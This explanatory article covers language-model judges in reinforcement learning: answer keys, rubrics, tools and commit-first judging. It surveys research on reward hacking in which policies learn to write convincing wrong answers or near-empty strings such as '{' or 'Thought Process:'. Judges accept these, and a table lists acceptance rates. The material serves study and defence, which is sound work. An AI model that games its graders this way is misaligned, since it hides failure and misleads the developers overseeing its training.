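# Giving AI judges reference answers, tools and private information during training

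## What a judge can know that the policy does not

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring procedure assigns it a number, and the training algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use it to make already fluent language models better at mathematics, programming, research or conversation. For some tasks a few lines of code can compute the score, for instance by comparing an integer with the known solution. Such simple code can't score essays and reports, and mathematical answers are also hard to check this way because they come in many equivalent forms. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that hand-written matching rules rejected 14% of correct responses on average. Developers therefore often use a second language model to do the scoring. This second model is the *judge*, the model in training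 is the *policy*, and the judge's score is the *reward*.

Training makes the policy better at whatever earns reward, including giving wrong answers that the judge mistakes for right ones. *Reward hacking* is when a policy raises its reward through flaws in the scoring, without doing the task any better. One remedy is to give the judge something relevant that the policy lacks, such as the correct answer, a private marking scheme or a program that runs code. This imbalance is called *information asymmetry*.

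### From a verdict to a reward

In each training step, the policy writes several responses to a question. The responses differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. The judge marks every response, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make the responses with better marks more probable. The process then repeats with new questions.

Much of the work on judges uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. An older method, PPO, trains an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares the responses to one question with each other. For a response with reward r, it computes

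advantage = (r − average reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. When the judge gives only a single mark at the end, every word of the response gets the same advantage. If bad reasoning happens to reach a correct answer, training therefore reinforces the reasoning along with the answer.

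With yes-or-no marks, the rarer acceptance is within a group, the larger the advantage of each accepted response. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) give this advantage as √(7(1 − q) / 8q) for a group of eight, where q is the share the judge accepts. It is about 2.5 if the judge accepts one response and about 0.5 if it accepts six. If the judge accepts all eight or none, every mark equals the average and the policy learns nothing from the group. A mistaken acceptance therefore does the most damage on a hard question, where it may be the only acceptance in its group.

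### What the reference answer supplies

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the judge as a function:

J(q, a\*, o) → {YES, NO}

Here q is the question, o is the policy's response and a\* is the *reference answer*, which the developers take to be correct and show only to the judge. A YES becomes a reward of 1 and a NO becomes a reward of 0.

Suppose the question asks what 18 pens cost at three for £2. The reference answer, a\*, is £12, and the policy has written five tidy lines of working that end in £14. A judge that can see a\* only has to notice that the two answers differ, which it can do without understanding the working. The same would be true for an olympiad question.

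Without a\* the function shrinks to J(q, o), and the judge is *reference-free*. Nothing in its input settles whether £14 is right. The judge can solve the problem itself, if it is capable enough, or it can go by how the response looks. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that reference-free judges mostly judge by appearance when they see a finished answer, so their verdicts track plausibility instead of correctness. An earlier experiment in *LiveBench* (2024), a benchmark for language models, is consistent with this. GPT-4 Turbo graded answers to competition mathematics and logic puzzles without a key, and its error rate was far too high for use, though *LiveBench* notes that a more detailed prompt might have helped.

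They were also too optimistic in assuming that a judge holding the true answer could "of course" grade correctly. A reference answer turns the task into a comparison, but a language model still makes the comparison, and Zhao and colleagues found judges that accepted a single colon as a match.

### How a high pass rate can hide wrong answers

A judge's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct responses it accepts, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong responses it accepts. EM is the share of the policy's responses that are correct. It stands for "exact match", because researchers often check correctness by matching the final answer against a known one.

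The judge's *pass rate* p, the share of all responses that it accepts, follows by splitting the responses into two piles. Correct responses make up a share EM of the total, and the judge accepts a fraction TPR of them. Wrong responses make up the remaining 1 − EM, and the judge accepts a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two gives

p = EM × TPR + (1 − EM) × FPR.

In a hypothetical example, a policy writes 1,000 responses, of which 200 are correct. The judge accepts 90% of the correct responses and, at first, 10% of the wrong ones. Training doesn't change the number of correct responses, but it changes the kind of wrong responses the policy writes until the judge accepts 80% of them.

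| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 200 | 200 |
| Correct responses accepted | 180 | 180 |
| Wrong responses accepted | 80 | 640 |
| Pass rate | 26% | 82% |
| Verdicts that are right | 90% | 34% |

The policy has learned no mathematics and still gets four in five answers wrong, even though its reward has tripled. Developers can detect this only with a *held-out check*, a measure of correctness that they use to audit the run and keep out of both the reward and the judge's input.

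The judge is the same in both columns. Its false positive rate rose because that rate is an average over the wrong responses the policy writes. Perhaps one wrong response in ten originally ended with a convincing but faulty check of its own result, which the judge accepted, and training then made such responses common. Zhou calls such a region of plausible but wrong answers that the judge accepts a "false-positive basin".

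Zhou also derives a limit on how far the pass rate can exceed EM. The gap, pass rate minus EM, equals (1 − EM) × FPR − EM × (1 − TPR), which is at most 1 − EM. In the example, the gap is 62 percentage points and the limit is 80. If a policy already answers 95% of questions correctly, the gap can be at most five points, so the danger is greatest when the policy is weak.

### The exploitable surface

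The *exploitable surface* is what matters for training. It is the set of responses that are wrong or worse, that the judge would still reward, and that the policy can find. A string of symbols that fools the judge is harmless if the policy never writes it. Lyu and colleagues point out that GRPO can reinforce a pattern only when the policy samples it and the judge rewards it.

Researchers usually report the judge's *static accuracy* instead, which is how often it is right on a fixed set of responses that nobody optimised against it. The samples are often small. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports a manual check of 100 gradings for each of several judges that had the correct answer. On mathematics, the false positive rate was 15% for Gemma-2-27b, 4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and zero for GPT-4o, which instead rejected correct answers at a rate of 10%.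 All the mathematical errors concerned units.

Such a check is a reasonable way to choose between judges for grading an exam, but it is weak evidence of what a policy will find during training. Even if all 100 gradings had concerned wrong answers, zero false positives would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. A training run tests the judge far more often. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, the policy wrote 256 responses per step for 300 steps, or 76,800 in all. A response that turns up once in a thousand attempts would appear about 77 times in such a run even if its frequency never rose, and each reward makes it rise. Training therefore selects for rare errors that hardly affect the average result of a static test.

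Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge to compare answers with references. On difficult cases, its precision (the share of its acceptances that were right) rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall (the share of correct answers it accepted) rose from 0.49 to 0.62. When they used each version in training, the policy hacked the fine-tuned judge but not the original.

Across 24 training runs, Lyu and colleagues tested which measurements taken beforehand best predicted the flaws the policy would exploit. They scored each measurement by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks an exploited flaw above an unexploited one, where guessing gives 0.5. Static accuracy scored 0.379, on the assumption that less accurate judges are exploited more. Multiplying how often the policy produces a flawed pattern by how often the judge accepts it gave a score of 0.974. The comparison is somewhat unfair to static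 accuracy, because a single figure per judge cannot rank that judge's flaws against one another. A fixed test aimed at particular flaws did far better, with the judge's false positive rate on each pattern scoring 0.937 on its own. The runs also used only one small policy, which the researchers had deliberately primed with the flawed patterns.

### Four kinds of advantage

Extra information is meant to make the judge harder to exploit by replacing some of its discretion with a check that has a definite outcome. Four kinds of information are in use.

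A judge with a **reference answer** can check whether a response matches it instead of working out whether the response is right. This check works best when a question has one short answer. It usually covers only the final answer, so a response with invalid reasoning can pass. When many different responses would be good, as with a short story, matching no longer has a clear meaning, and the reference can serve only as an example of quality.

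**Hidden criteria** suit tasks that have no single correct answer. The judge scores the response against a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for that task. For a letter of complaint to a landlord, the criteria might include whether the letter gives the date the heating failed and whether it gives a deadline for repair. These are close to questions of fact, so the judge relies less on taste than it would if asked, "Is this a good letter?" The policy does not see the rubric, because it might then satisfy the listed criteria and neglect everything else.

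References and rubrics exist before the policy responds. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls a judge that relies on such supplied material a fixed-context judge, and contrasts it with one that runs its own checks and uses the results before it decides. To run those checks, a judge needs **tools that produce new evidence**. With a code interpreter, it can run a program on test inputs instead of reading the code and guessing. With a search engine, it can compare a stated drug dosage with current prescribing information, which may be missing from both its instructions and its memory. Because the judge gathers this evidence in reaction to the response, it can test claims that nobody foresaw when writing the task, provided it chooses a sensible test.

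The last kind is **access to files or system state**. Policies increasingly work as agents that edit documents, change databases and operate software, and the text they return is a report on that work. If an agent writes that it has removed all duplicate customer records, a judge with access to the database can count any that remain, while a judge that sees only the text can assess only whether the report sounds competent. Similarly, a judge that can open a cited source can check whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

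Tools and access give the judge an information advantage only when the policy lacks them. If both can use the same search engine, the judge's checks may still be useful, but the policy can run the same checks and see the results first.

### Where the idea comes from

Machine learning had a theory of one-sided information well before language models served as judges. In *A new learning paradigm*, Vapnik and Vashist (2009) proposed that a teacher should supply explanations and comments with each training example, which they called "privileged" information after first calling it "hidden". *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) restates the idea formally. Ordinary training uses pairs (x, y) of an input and its label. The new scheme adds x\*, which is available only during training, to form triplets (x, x\*, y). For a program that classifies biopsy images as cancerous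 or not, x\* could be the pathologist's written report on each image.

Vapnik and Izmailov aimed to learn from fewer examples. In the ideal case, the bound on the learner's excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n examples, compared with 1/√n in the general case. They illustrate the difference as 320 examples against 100,000. Their learner receives the privileged information itself and has no incentive to deceive anyone. A policy trained by a judge with an answer key sees only the resulting marks, and it gains from errors in the marking.

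*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early source on language-model judges, lists "reference-guided grading" as one of three ways to use a judge. The researchers found that GPT-4 misgraded elementary mathematics problems it could solve when asked separately, because the answers it was grading misled it. They tested three prompts on ten mathematics questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders, for 20 trials per prompt. With the default prompt, GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of the 20 trials. The failures fell to six when the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, though in many cases it copied a mistake from the answers it was grading. They fell to three when the prompt included a reference answer.

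Twenty trials are too few to establish a difference between six failures and three, though the drop from 14 is hard to attribute to chance. Nobody trained a policy against these judges, so the counts measure only accuracy on fixed answers. In Zheng and colleagues' test, the judge, GPT-4, also wrote the reference itself, in a separate step and without seeing the candidates' answers. It therefore had no information it couldn't have produced itself, and its grading improved because it had its own answer before it saw the wrong ones.

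## A judge with no answer key, and one that must solve the problem first

The effect of an answer key is easiest to measure against a training run that had none. Zhou did such a run with Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, as both the policy and the judge. The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers.

### Training a model on its own approval

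In each round, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. The model then graded each answer without a reference answer, using the question, the final number and a short trace of the working. Zhou paired accepted and rejected answers to the same question and trained the policy on the pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

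Qwen3-4B normally solves most GSM8K problems. Zhou cut its accuracy to 21% by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and making it reply in a terse data format. This was done deliberately to give the policy many wrong answers to make more convincing, without changing the task.

Zhou compared the policy's final answers on 1,319 held-out test questions with the dataset's solutions. Over two rounds of training, the judge's pass rate on these questions rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. When Zhou extended training to five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy stayed flat.

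The policy and the judge were the same model, so training might have made the judge more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou froze the original judge and had it grade the policy's wrong answers from before and after training, on a subset of 128 test questions. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, so the answers had changed. Among the wrong answers it accepted, those from after training were shorter on average, with a tidy structure and incorrect arithmetic.

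A control run used the same data and algorithm but rewarded exact matches with the known solution. Accuracy rose by three points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than one point. With the judge's reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points while accuracy stayed flat. This comparison links the inflated pass rate to the judge. But even a perfect reward improved the policy only slightly under this recipe, so the flat accuracy is weaker evidence against the judge than the rising pass rate.

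Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found the same pattern under more ordinary conditions: GRPO, separate judges that never changed, and policies that wrote out their working. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy raised its pass rate from 57% to 91% in 150 steps, while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the same policy's pass rate rose only from 47% to 58%, but its accuracy still didn't improve. When Wang used the true answers as the reward, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy rose by 5.4 points, but the 0.5-billion-parameter policy showed no detectable gain.

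One of Wang's examples shows what the judges miss. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored this answer 0.82 out of 1.

The held-out check that exposed these failures needs known answers only for its own questions, so developers can use it to audit a run whose training questions have no key. Even 128 questions can be enough. With accuracy near 20%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points on 128 questions and about one point on 1,319, so either set can show that accuracy has not risen to match a 22-point rise in the pass rate. The audit questions must resemble the training questions, or the policy may learn tricks that the audit never elicits.

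### A panel that must agree

Judges from different developers may share a blind spot. Zhou gave the policy's wrong answers to Llama-3.1-8B from Meta and Gemma-3-12B from Google, neither of which was used in the training. Llama's false positive rate rose from 48% on the policy's answers before training to 57% on its answers afterward, and Gemma's rose from 76% to 92%. The rate for a larger Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, rose from 57% to 77%.

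A panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma accepted an answer only when all three agreed. After training, it still accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers across three runs, and the lowest rate in any run was 55%.

Shared errors explain only part of this. After training, the three judges separately accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers. If their errors had been independent, the panel would still have accepted 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92, or about 47%. Requiring unanimity helps when each judge rarely errs, but here each judge accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Correlation between their errors added the other eight points. Correlation can matter more in larger panels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates that ten judges with an average error correlation of 0.21 provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

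When Zhou then used the unanimous panel as the training reward, the panel's false positive rate rose from 41% to 73%. The 14-billion-parameter judge, which was not on the panel, had its false positive rate rise from 56% to 85%.

It is less certain how widely such errors transfer. In Wang's experiments, wrong answers learned against the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, and those learned against larger Qwen judges fooled it only partly. Hacking also does not always occur. When Zhou repeated the self-play with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose significantly in three of five runs.

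### Solving before comparing

Zhou's remedy changes the order in which the judge works. Zhou first prompted Qwen3-4B to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject when uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. The second prompt required the judge to write "My answer:" and a number before making any comparison, and a response passed only if its final answer matched that number. The false positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout, as it could under the first prompt.

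Zhou attributes the difference to *anchoring*, meaning that a judge that reads an answer first tends to reproduce it, as GPT-4 did when it copied mistakes from the answers it was grading. But the second prompt also replaced the judge's overall verdict with a fixed matching rule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the order of the steps.

The 1.2% comes from a sample with fewer than a hundred wrong answers, so it represents about one accepted wrong answer. A larger test supports it. Zhou hid the policy's answers from the judge altogether, had it solve all 1,319 test problems, and accepted a response when its answer matched the judge's. This procedure accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

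The judge had no answer key, so its advantage must have come from computation that the policy lacked. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems when it worked them out, as the judge did, and 21% in the clipped format that Zhou imposed on the policy. The answer the judge committed to then served as its reference answer. The advantage would have been smaller if the policy had been free to reason at the same length.

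The method also worked as a training reward. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy stayed roughly flat, as expected, since exact-match rewards had added only three points with the same recipe.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, examined the default judge prompts in eight widely used evaluation frameworks. None of the 24 prompts for tasks where committing first makes sense had the judge do so, and nine used the step-by-step instruction that had failed in Zhou's test.

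### What the judge's own ability guarantees

Zhou derives a limit on the errors of a judge that commits to an answer independently. Suppose the policy's answer is wrong. The judge accepts it only if its own answer is the same, in which case the judge is wrong too. Acceptance therefore can't be more frequent than the judge's own errors:

FPR ≤ 1 − solve accuracy.

Solve accuracy here means the judge's accuracy on problems the policy got wrong. A solve accuracy of 93% puts the ceiling at 7%, and the measured 1.2% is below it. With the first prompt, the figure was 71.9%, about ten times the ceiling, so the judge cannot have been comparing the responses with answers it had worked out independently.

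The real rate is usually below the ceiling because two wrong answers often differ. If s is the judge's solve accuracy and m is the chance that its wrong answer coincides with the policy's wrong answer, then

FPR = (1 − s) × m.

Zhou's figures imply an m of about 0.012 ÷ 0.07, or 0.17. Multiple-choice questions give much higher values because they have few wrong options. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on such questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice.

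The next table applies both values of m to judges of different ability. For simplicity, it assumes that a judge solves the same share of problems whether the policy's answer is right or wrong.

| Judge's solve accuracy | Ceiling on FPR | FPR if m = 0.17 | FPR if m = 0.6 | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 7% | 1% | 4% | 93% |
| 50% | 50% | 9% | 30% | 50% |
| 10% | 90% | 15% | 54% | 10% |

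The 90% ceiling in the bottom row rules out almost nothing. The judge in that row also rejects nine in ten correct answers, because it can't recognise a solution it failed to find. It accepts a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones, so training on its verdicts would push the policy toward wrong answers.

Training can also raise m. If the judge makes the same mistake each time it solves a problem, the policy earns reward whenever it makes that mistake too, so it learns to repeat it. The false positive rate then rises towards the ceiling.

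Gozel observed something similar in a search over computer programs. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs per round for twelve rounds, and the two best-scoring programs seeded each new batch. Half of each score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel used hidden tests to count the programs that scored at least 0.8 but were wrong. The table gives the counts for the two tasks where such programs appeared, with two runs in each condition.

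| Task | Ordinary judge | Judge that committed first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Parsing written durations | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the interval task, the judge's own program was correct. On the duration task, its program accepted malformed input, and the search produced more high-scoring programs with hidden faults than before. One run ended with programs that passed two-thirds of the hidden checks, the same fraction as the judge's own program.

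Even the judge's success on the intervals task was partly luck. When Gozel asked it to solve that task three more times, it succeeded once. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, succeeded all three times, so a judge's general strength is a poor guide to what it can solve. Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, tested only four small tasks.

Zhou found a similar threshold on harder programming problems, where judges picked the best of 16 programs. When an 8-billion-parameter judge committed to its own solution first, the gap between its pass rate and the true pass rate fell from 38 to 23 points. The gap grew from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

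The guarantee no longer holds if the committed answer comes from the policy being trained. Some methods use the most common answer among the policy's samples as the key. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a run on AIME25, a set of competition problems, in which nearly all of these keys were wrong. The policy's answers became almost unanimous, and its accuracy fell to zero.

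### Why the answers must match exactly

Zhou's derivation needs a comparison that requires no judgement. This is easy with whole numbers, such as 31 and 41, but two correct proofs may share hardly a sentence, and two correct programs may use different algorithms. A judge that has written its own proof must still decide whether the policy's different proof is valid, and it can again mistake a convincing error for a correct step. This may be one reason why having the judge commit to its own solution first left a gap of 23 points on programming problems. The gap was almost the same for a judge with 14 billion parameters as for the one with 8 billion.

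Exact matching also works poorly when there are few possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, any two wrong answers are identical, so m equals 1 and the judge's false positive rate equals its error rate. The method suits questions with a short, definite answer drawn from a large range. Answer keys are also most useful for these questions.

### Why accurate policies leave little to exploit

Zhou's other bound, that the gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed 1 − EM, follows from arithmetic alone. The experiments show how close training comes to that limit.

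| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B policy, reasoning suppressed | 21% | 79 points | 74 points |
| 8B policy, reasoning suppressed | 32% | 68 points | 62 points |
| 4B policy, free to reason | 84% | 16 points | 9 points |
| 4B policy, TruthfulQA | 89% | 11 points | −4 points |

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its negative gap means the judge wrongly rejected more answers than it wrongly accepted.

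The policies with suppressed reasoning reached over 90% of the available gap. The accurate policies had a low gap because they had few wrong answers to disguise, but the judge was still unreliable. In the third setting, it accepted 54% of the wrong answers even after training. A low gap can therefore hide an unreliable judge, whose failures would show again if developers moved the policy on to harder problems.

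### When a judge can replace the answer key

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) report the best result for a reference-free judge among these experiments. Their judge has about 26 billion parameters and estimates only the probability that the final answer is correct. They asked it twice with the options in opposite orders, averaged the results, and *calibrated* the average on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, so that answers scored at 0.8 should be right about 80% of the time. They then trained the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, on competition mathematics for 100 steps of a GRPO variant, with this probability as the reward.

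| Reward in training | Accuracy on the MATH500 test |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge, same underlying model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The random reward is a useful control because Qwen models sometimes improve at mathematics even when the reward carries no information. Here it added almost nothing, so the gain can be attributed to the judge's reward. Agnihotri and Kapoor also scored every training response against the answer key but gave that score zero weight in the reward, so it served as a held-out check on the training questions themselves. The average reward stayed four to six points below true accuracy throughout, with no sign of reward hacking.

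That resistance can't be credited to calibration, because the ordinary judge had received the same correction and the 1.3-point difference between the two is within the noise of single runs. The judge was about fifteen times the size of the policy, and the policy could already solve 72% of the test problems. Size isn't sufficient protection either, since a judge with about the same size advantage in Wang's experiments still came to accept more wrong answers. Training for more than 100 steps might have exposed weaknesses in this judge too.

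The results were different on hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor selected 1,758 training problems that the base model solved in at most three of eight attempts, and trained for 50 steps. The policy reached 74.1% with the reference-free reward and 75.3% with the answer key. This difference is not statistically significant, but accuracy on the training problems near the end of training was also lower with the reference-free reward, at 19.6% against 23.0%.

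This shortfall came from a less informative reward rather than from hacking, since the share of wrong answers that the judge called correct stayed at 9–10%. The judge's average probability was 0.28 when only 17% of answers were right. Correct answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, whereas an answer key would have given 1 and 0. Some of this difference was by design, because the reward in this run also gave partial credit for the steps before the first error.

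A judge can make many mistakes and still provide a useful training signal if the mistakes are unrelated. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared the parameter changes that different rewards would produce on the same responses. Flipping up to 30% of the correct labels at random preserved the direction of the change, because mistakes peculiar to single problems cancelled out over a large batch. Flipping the same share by a common rule, which penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, destroyed that direction. Reward hacking causes the second kind of mistake, because it produces styles of wrong answer that the judge accepts on every problem.

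An answer key therefore helps most on problems the judge can't solve, which tend to be the hard ones that a capable policy can still learn from. It is also needed when reasoning alone can't produce the answer. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on fixed answers to questions about perovskite solar cells. Without reference answers, Claude Opus rejected 31% of the correct answers because it couldn't independently verify statistics about the underlying corpus. Two smaller judges couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones.

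Developers can find many of these problems before training. Gozel had each judge attempt every task three times and scored the attempts against hidden checks. This cost about 15 pence for the more expensive judge. The test needs known answers only for a sample of each type of problem. Reference answers are most worth writing for the types where the judge fails the sample, because its verdicts there are a poor substitute for an answer key.

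## A judge that holds the correct answer to a maths problem

When a question has one short answer that the developers know, a program can mark it without a language model by extracting the policy's final answer and comparing it with the key. Huang and colleagues tested three widely used programs of this kind. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but they also rejected some correct answers.

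### Why matching rules reject correct answers

The simplest of the three programs compares strings of characters. The other two parse mathematical notation, so they can treat 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number. Even so, nobody can write a rule for every equivalence in advance. An angle of 0.5π is the same as 90°, and "3 hours" is the same as "180 minutes", but a program can match them only if it has information about what the numbers measure.

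The rejection rate averaged 14% but varied widely between datasets. For answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, it reached 22% on Skywork-OR1, a set of challenging maths problems. On WebInstruct-Verified, which covers science more broadly, Hugging Face's program rejected 53% of correct answers. The rate also rose with the strength of the model writing the answers. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex problems that only strong models solve and whose answers the rules misjudge, so the rules become less accurate as training improves the model.

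If a GRPO group contains two correct responses and the program wrongly rejects one, the rejected response can get a negative advantage, and training then makes the model less likely to produce it.

Huang and colleagues therefore had a language model with the reference answer recheck only the responses that the rules had rejected. They used this hybrid judge to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, another set of maths problems, and averaged the trained model's scores on six maths tests.

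| Judge in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0% |
| Rules alone | 55.0% |
| Rules, then a small general model | 57.3% |
| Rules, then the same model fine-tuned to mark answers | 55.6% |

The general model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had no special training in marking. It added 2.3 points to the score and 26% to the training time.

### How better marking made a judge easier to fool

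The last row of the table shows the result of training against the judge whose precision and recall improved with fine-tuning. Its score of 55.6% is little better than that of the rules alone, and even this overstates its performance, because each score in the table is the highest reached during its run.

After about 450 training steps, the reward from this judge surged. At each checkpoint, Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o mark responses to 1,000 training questions, and its marks later fell steeply. The policy had started to answer with a single character, such as "{", or with long gibberish.

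The rules correctly rejected those responses. But a hybrid judge passes every response the rules reject to the model, which can still accept it. Applying strict rules first therefore allows the judge to recover correct answers but gives no protection against false acceptances by the model.

Fine-tuning seems to have made the judge better at comparing real answers but worse at detecting when there was no answer. Lyu and colleagues later found that the fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while the original judge accepted it on 13%. A test set made of genuine attempts at problems cannot reveal this weakness. Fine-tuning may not be the only cause, because Huang and colleagues also included the question in the fine-tuned judge's prompt but not in the original's, and this difference matters a good deal.

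The policy did not exploit the original judge during the training run, but the judge was still vulnerable. It accepted 24% of the symbol-only answers that Huang and colleagues gave it. They suspect that their policy was too weak to exploit this flaw, and which flaw a policy exploits first does depend partly on what it tends to write.

Another judge, xVerify-3B, did much better. Its developers trained it to give a verdict without written reasoning. It accepted six common types of meaningless answer at most about 1% of the time, and during a training run the average reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because a response can influence a judge's reasoning when the judge writes it out, and because training on plain right-or-wrong verdicts may teach a judge to ignore irrelevant text.

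### Judges that accept an empty response

Zhao and colleagues ran into the problem with a far larger judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B comparing each response with the reference answer. The smaller model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments). On 5,000 new questions, 94% of its responses contained only "Thought Process:" and another 3% contained only "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct.

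The run used REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO, so the failure isn't limited to GRPO. It also included a small penalty for drifting from the original model, but this did not prevent the collapse.

To find out how common the weakness was, Zhao and colleagues submitted ten strings as complete responses:

- a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon
- "Thought process:" and "Let's solve this problem step by step."
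- "Solution" and its equivalents in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish

They tried each string on more than 18,000 questions from five datasets. Three contain maths problems: GSM8K, the harder MATH, and AIME, which is drawn from a competition for strong school students. The other two, Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning, contain questions from many fields. None of the strings contains an answer, so a judge was wrong whenever it accepted one.

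| Judge | Blank space, GSM8K | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K | Average over all strings and datasets | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 89% | 87% | 81% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89% | 91% | 67% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 54% | 15% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 15% | 13% | 31% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15% | 6% | 12% | 58% |
| General-Verifier | 53% | under 1% | 10% | 87% |
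| o1 | 17% | 37% | 6% | 37% |

The highest rate matters more for training than the average, because a policy needs only one string that works. General-Verifier, a small model fine-tuned to compare answers, rejected most of the strings almost every time, but it accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of the AIME problems.

These judges marked ordinary answers well. On 500 responses that people had also marked, agreement with the human verdicts was 0.88 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.90 for GPT-4o, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because GPT-4o is itself vulnerable to such strings, the audits by Huang and colleagues may have understated the hacking they found.

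All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones vary in what they accept. When Lyu and colleagues audited two newer judges with 14 strings, Qwen3.8-27B accepted almost nothing, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" on 85% of problems but rarely accepted the others. Both judges marked without seeing the question, which makes the audit easier to pass.

### How a judge can overlook the response

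A judge given the correct answer, £12, and an empty response should reject the response. Zhao and colleagues even instructed the judge in its prompt to reject anything unclear or incomplete.

They tentatively suggest that the judge compares the reference answer with its own answer instead of the policy's. It solves the question, gets £12, finds that this matches the reference answer and outputs "yes". They occasionally saw Claude 4 do this, but rarely saw it in other models. A judge that does this might also overrule a reference answer that differs from its own.

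Removing the question tests the explanation, because it leaves the judge with nothing to solve. When Qwen2.5-72B saw only the response and the reference answer, its average false positive rate fell from 88% to zero on GSM8K, from 79% to 3% on MATH and from 54% to zero on AIME, which fits the explanation well. On NaturalReasoning, though, the rate only fell from 62% to 50%, so something else must account for the errors that remained.

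Zhao and colleagues also asked the judge to reason step by step, sampled five verdicts and took the majority. The table compares the results of this method with those of a single immediate verdict, averaged over the ten strings.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88% → 96% | 79% → 81% | 54% → 38% |
| Llama-3-70B | 83% → 97% | 88% → 83% | 89% → 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% → 88% | 22% → 52% | 4% → 4% |
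| Llama-3-8B | 79% → 78% | 86% → 43% | 82% → 8% |

Qwen2.5-7B was a fairly resistant judge without reasoning, but with reasoning it accepted most empty responses to easy problems. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the model and the subject, and that developers should use the technique with caution.

The figures also support their explanation. When the judges reasoned, all four accepted the strings most often on GSM8K, which has the easiest problems, and least often on AIME, which has the hardest. We would expect this if a judge says yes whenever its own solution matches the reference answer. A direct test would check whether each judge accepts empty responses on exactly the problems it can solve.

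The immediate verdicts of the Llama models don't fit. Llama-3-8B accepted 82% of the strings on AIME, where a model of its size would rarely find the answer. It may have tended to accept any response that contained nothing to object to.

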